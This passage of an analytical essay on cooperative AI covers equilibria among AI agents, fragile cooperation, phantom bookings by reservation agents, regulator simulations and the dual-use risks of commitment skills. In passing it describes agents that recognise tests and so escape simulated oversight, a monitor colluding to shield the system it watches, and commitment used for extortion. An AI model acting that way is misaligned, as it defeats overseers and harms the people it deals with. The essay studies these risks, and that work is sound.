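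The difficulty of computing equilibria matters more for prediction. A regulator who wants to know what hundreds of agents with thousands of options will do cannot count on computing an equilibrium, and should not assume that the agents have reached one. Better algorithms may help with typical cases. *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Deng, 2025) describes new methods for approximating equilibria, found using language models. The worst cases would remain hard, but they may never arise in a marketplace.

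### Cooperation that collapses suddenly

A mechanism that works in a pilot can fail after a small change, such as a longer delay in detecting defection. The standard theory of repeated games assumes that everyone sees a defection at once. Suppose an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 can defect for *k* rounds before its partners find out. It gains 1 point in each of those rounds and loses 2 in every later one, so cooperation is stable only if δᵏ ≥ 1/3, where δ is the discount factor. The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.33 if detection takes one round, 0.58 if it takes two, 0.80 if it takes five and 0.90 if it takes ten.

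*Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks* (Moon and Conitzer, 2015) studied such delays. When one agent stops cooperating, its partners have less to lose by stopping too, so the partner closest to its own threshold may stop next, and then that agent's partners. This may explain why cooperation collapsed so abruptly in the paper's experiments when the value of cooperation or the discount factor changed.

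An adopter has good reason to be wary, because a trial among fifty agents that hear about every defection within a round is weak evidence of how fifty thousand agents that hear about it after ten rounds would behave. But Moon and Conitzer also proved that each network has a single largest set of agents that can cooperate forever, and gave an efficient way to compute it. An operator that knew its network and the payoffs could work out how close it was to the point where cooperation fails, and could move away from that point by publishing defections faster.

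*Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (2026) describes networks that jump from defection to cooperation when neighbours can switch together and the benefit of cooperating is high enough. An operator might therefore do better to recruit groups of agents that already trade with each other than to recruit the same number one by one.

### Payoffs and actions that nobody has written down

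All these calculations need payoffs, which a real operator has to guess. In the earlier example of a contract, a defector gives the other agent 2 points, which is enough if exploiting a cooperator earns 4. If it actually earns 6, the defector keeps 4, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the contract fails even though the proof is correct. A penalty of 5 would work whenever exploitation earns less than 8, but an agent wrongly judged to have defected would also lose more. Asking the agents for their payoffs doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that wants a small penalty will understate what it could gain by cheating. Stastny and colleagues list the assumption that each agent knows the other's payoffs among the limits of their own experiments.

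A more serious problem arises when a model leaves out actions that agents can take. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to guarantee their own users a table, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot eat out. A designer who had modelled only honest bookings and cancellations could have proved a correct theorem about that model, but it would not have covered phantom bookings or overbooking.

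Trivedi and colleagues argue that this is normal, because people, institutions and other algorithms all adapt to a new system once it is in use. Some rules can work even against actions that nobody foresaw. A deposit on every booking would make phantom bookings expensive even if the designer had never thought of them, though honest diners would pay it too. The designer can also use logs from a live platform to see what agents have learned to do and correct the model.

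### An interaction without an owner

Each reservation system in this story works as its owner intends. A firm that gave up phantom bookings alone would lose tables to its two rivals. Suppose a shared register of real bookings would cost $3 million and save each firm $2 million. The three firms together would gain $3 million after paying for it, but none would build it alone. A firm has more reason to improve its own agent and keep the extra customers than to improve the interaction and share the benefit with its competitors. In earlier successes of market design, by contrast, someone had the power to change the rules.

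In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation complained of "limited attention" from companies and governments. Part of the reason may be that no single company or government would profit from solving the problem, so even careful and well-informed ones can ignore it.

When agents meet on a platform, its operator comes closest to being responsible for whether they cooperate. A restaurant booking site can require deposits, and it has a reason to, because diners who find their table gone will stop using the site. But the operator's interests differ from the public's. A site that earns a commission on every sale may be content with agents that cooperate to keep prices high.

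Firms can sometimes manage without an owner. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe research on "disarmament", in which players take turns giving up some of their options. Each player does so because the other will then continue, and each checks that the other has taken its step. Two reservation firms could cut their phantom bookings from 100 a night to 90, then to 80, and so on. A firm that cheated would gain at most the value of a few bookings before its rival stopped. The method does not work in every game, and deciding whether it can work in a particular game is NP-hard in general. Each firm must also be able to verify the other's bookings, so they would still need something like the register.

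### Researchers who cannot train the models

Some ideas from cooperative AI would require developers to train models differently. Trivedi and colleagues, four of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that the field's insights "remain peripheral" to the way companies train their leading models. As they describe it, a model learns first from a fixed collection of text, then from a fixed measure of which answers are good, and developers judge it on fixed tests. The model never faces another agent that changes its strategy in response. They want developers to test models in environments with partners that adapt.

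Few people outside the large AI companies can change how current models are trained. Other researchers can write prompts and sometimes fine-tune an older model, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 in their experiment on surrogate goals. By the time these researchers publish, the companies have moved to newer models.

Tewolde's focus on the rules of the interaction avoids this problem. Regulators might also influence agents that they cannot train. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a trading strategy that harms the market but is hard to detect there. A regulator could run copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easier to spot, and fine the owners real money. Suppose the strategy earns $10,000 in the real market, and one situation in twenty is a simulation. An agent that cannot tell which is which loses by using the strategy if

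0.05 × fine > 0.95 × $10,000,

so the fine has to exceed $190,000. The regulator would need copies of the agents, which is another kind of access. And the threat works only while agents cannot recognise a simulation, which is doubtful for models that already recognise some tests.

### Too early to test, too late to matter

Until large numbers of agents with different owners trade with each other, nobody can test advice about such trade in practice. In its call for research on capabilities, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to explain why their results should apply to more advanced agents in complex settings. The request is reasonable, but experiments on current models alone can hardly satisfy it.

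Delay can make problems harder to fix. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system within days, while organisations and legislators need months or years. Once agents and their users have settled into a bad equilibrium, they may lose too much by leaving it. A restaurant that has bought overbooking software cannot switch it off without having empty tables for as long as the phantom bookings continue. The Center on Long-Term Risk fears an extreme version of this problem, in which early commitments rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

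Untested theory deserves the most attention when a decision is hard to undo. A marketplace can try a fee on a thousand trades and change it the following week, so it loses little by adopting the fee before the theory is complete, or by ignoring the theory. An identity standard is much harder to replace once thousands of companies have built it into their payment systems, but the people who write standards may be the least willing to rely on untested theory.

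### Skills that help an extortionist

Some researchers hesitate to put their results into practice. *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a talk by Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, warns that an agent that understands others can deceive them more easily, and that an agent that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat.

In the game of Bach and Stravinsky, a player can use commitment both to avoid miscoordination and to gain an advantage. If A can bind itself to Bach before B chooses, B's best reply is Bach. The players avoid the outcome in which both get 0, but A gets 4 of the 5 points. If both players bind themselves to their own favourites at the same moment, both get 0. Coordination can similarly help sellers keep prices high, or help a monitor shield the system it should be watching.

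*Cooperative AI*, a personal post by one of the foundation's staff, answers that developers outside the field are building these skills anyway, so researchers should study and try to steer them. That is a good reason to study the skills, but a weaker reason to publish methods that make agents better at them.

Clifton and Martin propose "differential progress", which means concentrating on skills that reliably raise social welfare and avoiding those that are dangerously dual-use. Surrogate goals are a plausible candidate because they reduce the damage from threats without making threats more profitable. The foundation still considers it an open question how far such selective development is possible and invites research on it.

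It is hard to tell whether a given piece of work would do more good than harm. For example, a training method might improve agents' ability to make credible commitments. With invented numbers, suppose the share of ordinary trades that succeed rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and each successful trade is worth 3 points to the two sides together. Where one agent can threaten another, successful extortion rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and each case does 8 points of damage. The method then adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points per attempted trade and does 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 points of damage per opportunity for extortion. It does good overall only if attempted trades are more than twice as common as opportunities for extortion, and nobody knows what that ratio will be among the agents of 2030.

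Tendencies are no easier to classify than skills. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one setting and worsen conflict in another. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) say that researchers often judge cooperation by an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach, and that existing formal definitions also lead to errors.

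Researchers who choose a measure of welfare also take sides in disputes like the one between Bach and Stravinsky. If they measure total payoff, an agent that steers its partner to Bach counts as more cooperative than one that steers towards Stravinsky. The ranking reverses if they measure the payoff of whoever gets less. Researchers can at least report several measures and be more confident about a method that improves all of them.

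### When proofs become cheap

A shortage of proofs is probably not what holds the field back, since AI can now produce them in large numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing on average, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

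Golowich used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to generate results on approximate equilibria that depend on two conjectures, "PCP for PPAD" and "ETH for PPAD". *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced a proof of the first, but still treats it as an assumption in its own work on the hardness of computing equilibria.

Another theorem in Golowich's paper, about a related kind of game, assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Less than seven weeks after the paper's date, OpenAI announced that its models had produced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the journalist Mariella Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Such a proof removes the theorem's support. "ETH for PPAD", a separate assumption,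 also looks less safe, because a faster method for the logic problem can speed up the search for equilibria.

These results don't give the operator of an agent marketplace a reason to change its rules. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) describes a similar gap in a public project where AI agents work on that problem. Each successful check establishes something precise, but that can still be far from the question that matters. In cooperative AI, a computer can confirm that a contract makes cooperation stable in a game with two actions, but not, from the proof alone, that the agents have only two actions.

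Even before 2026, proofs were not the hardest part of this research. Tewolde notes that the proof ideas behind all four of *CoopEval*'s mechanisms were already known. Making proofs easier to produce therefore mostly shifts the bottleneck to choosing how to model the situation, though it can help with that choice too. For example, someone who knows a marketplace would have to describe it in twenty different ways, with slower news, hidden actions or partners that change their names, but an AI system could then look for a proof or a counterexample in each. A rule that holds in eighteen of the twenty is more likely to work in practice than one that holds only in the version its inventor had in mind.

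### Should experiments come first?

*CoopEval* provides the best argument for putting experiments first. One theorem covers all its mechanisms but gives no indication of how differently they perform, so a designer who relied on it might have chosen reputation, the weakest mechanism. Theory also could not have shown how much depends on prompt wording or how agents vote. If payoffs and actions are uncertain as well, it seems sensible to build something, see how it fails, and later prove theorems about whatever works.

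Theorists can answer that experimental results go out of date as models change, and that newer models behave more like the players in their theory. In *CoopEval*, the only model that sometimes cooperated without a mechanism was GPT-4o, the oldest. Tewolde also cites two 2025 studies, one in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, and another in which reasoning models became free-riders. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selecting for the models that earned most also brought cooperation close to what the theorem permits. A platform that relied on the cooperation seen in older models would have run into trouble with newer ones, as game theory would have predicted.

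Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that behavioural and experimental approaches have a place, but argue that game theory is the natural foundation because it provides the language for describing situations where several agents pursue their own goals. Researchers tested mediators and conditional contracts on language models because theorists had described them first, which supports this argument to some extent.

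Experiments still deserve priority for a marketplace that is about to open. Its operator has to choose between mechanisms that all seem sound in theory, can test them on the models its customers use, and can correct a mistake within weeks. The theorists' case is stronger for decisions that are hard to reverse and for agents that do not exist yet. An experiment with today's models cannot show how two far more capable agents would use binding commitments, and it would be risky to find out in a live payment system.
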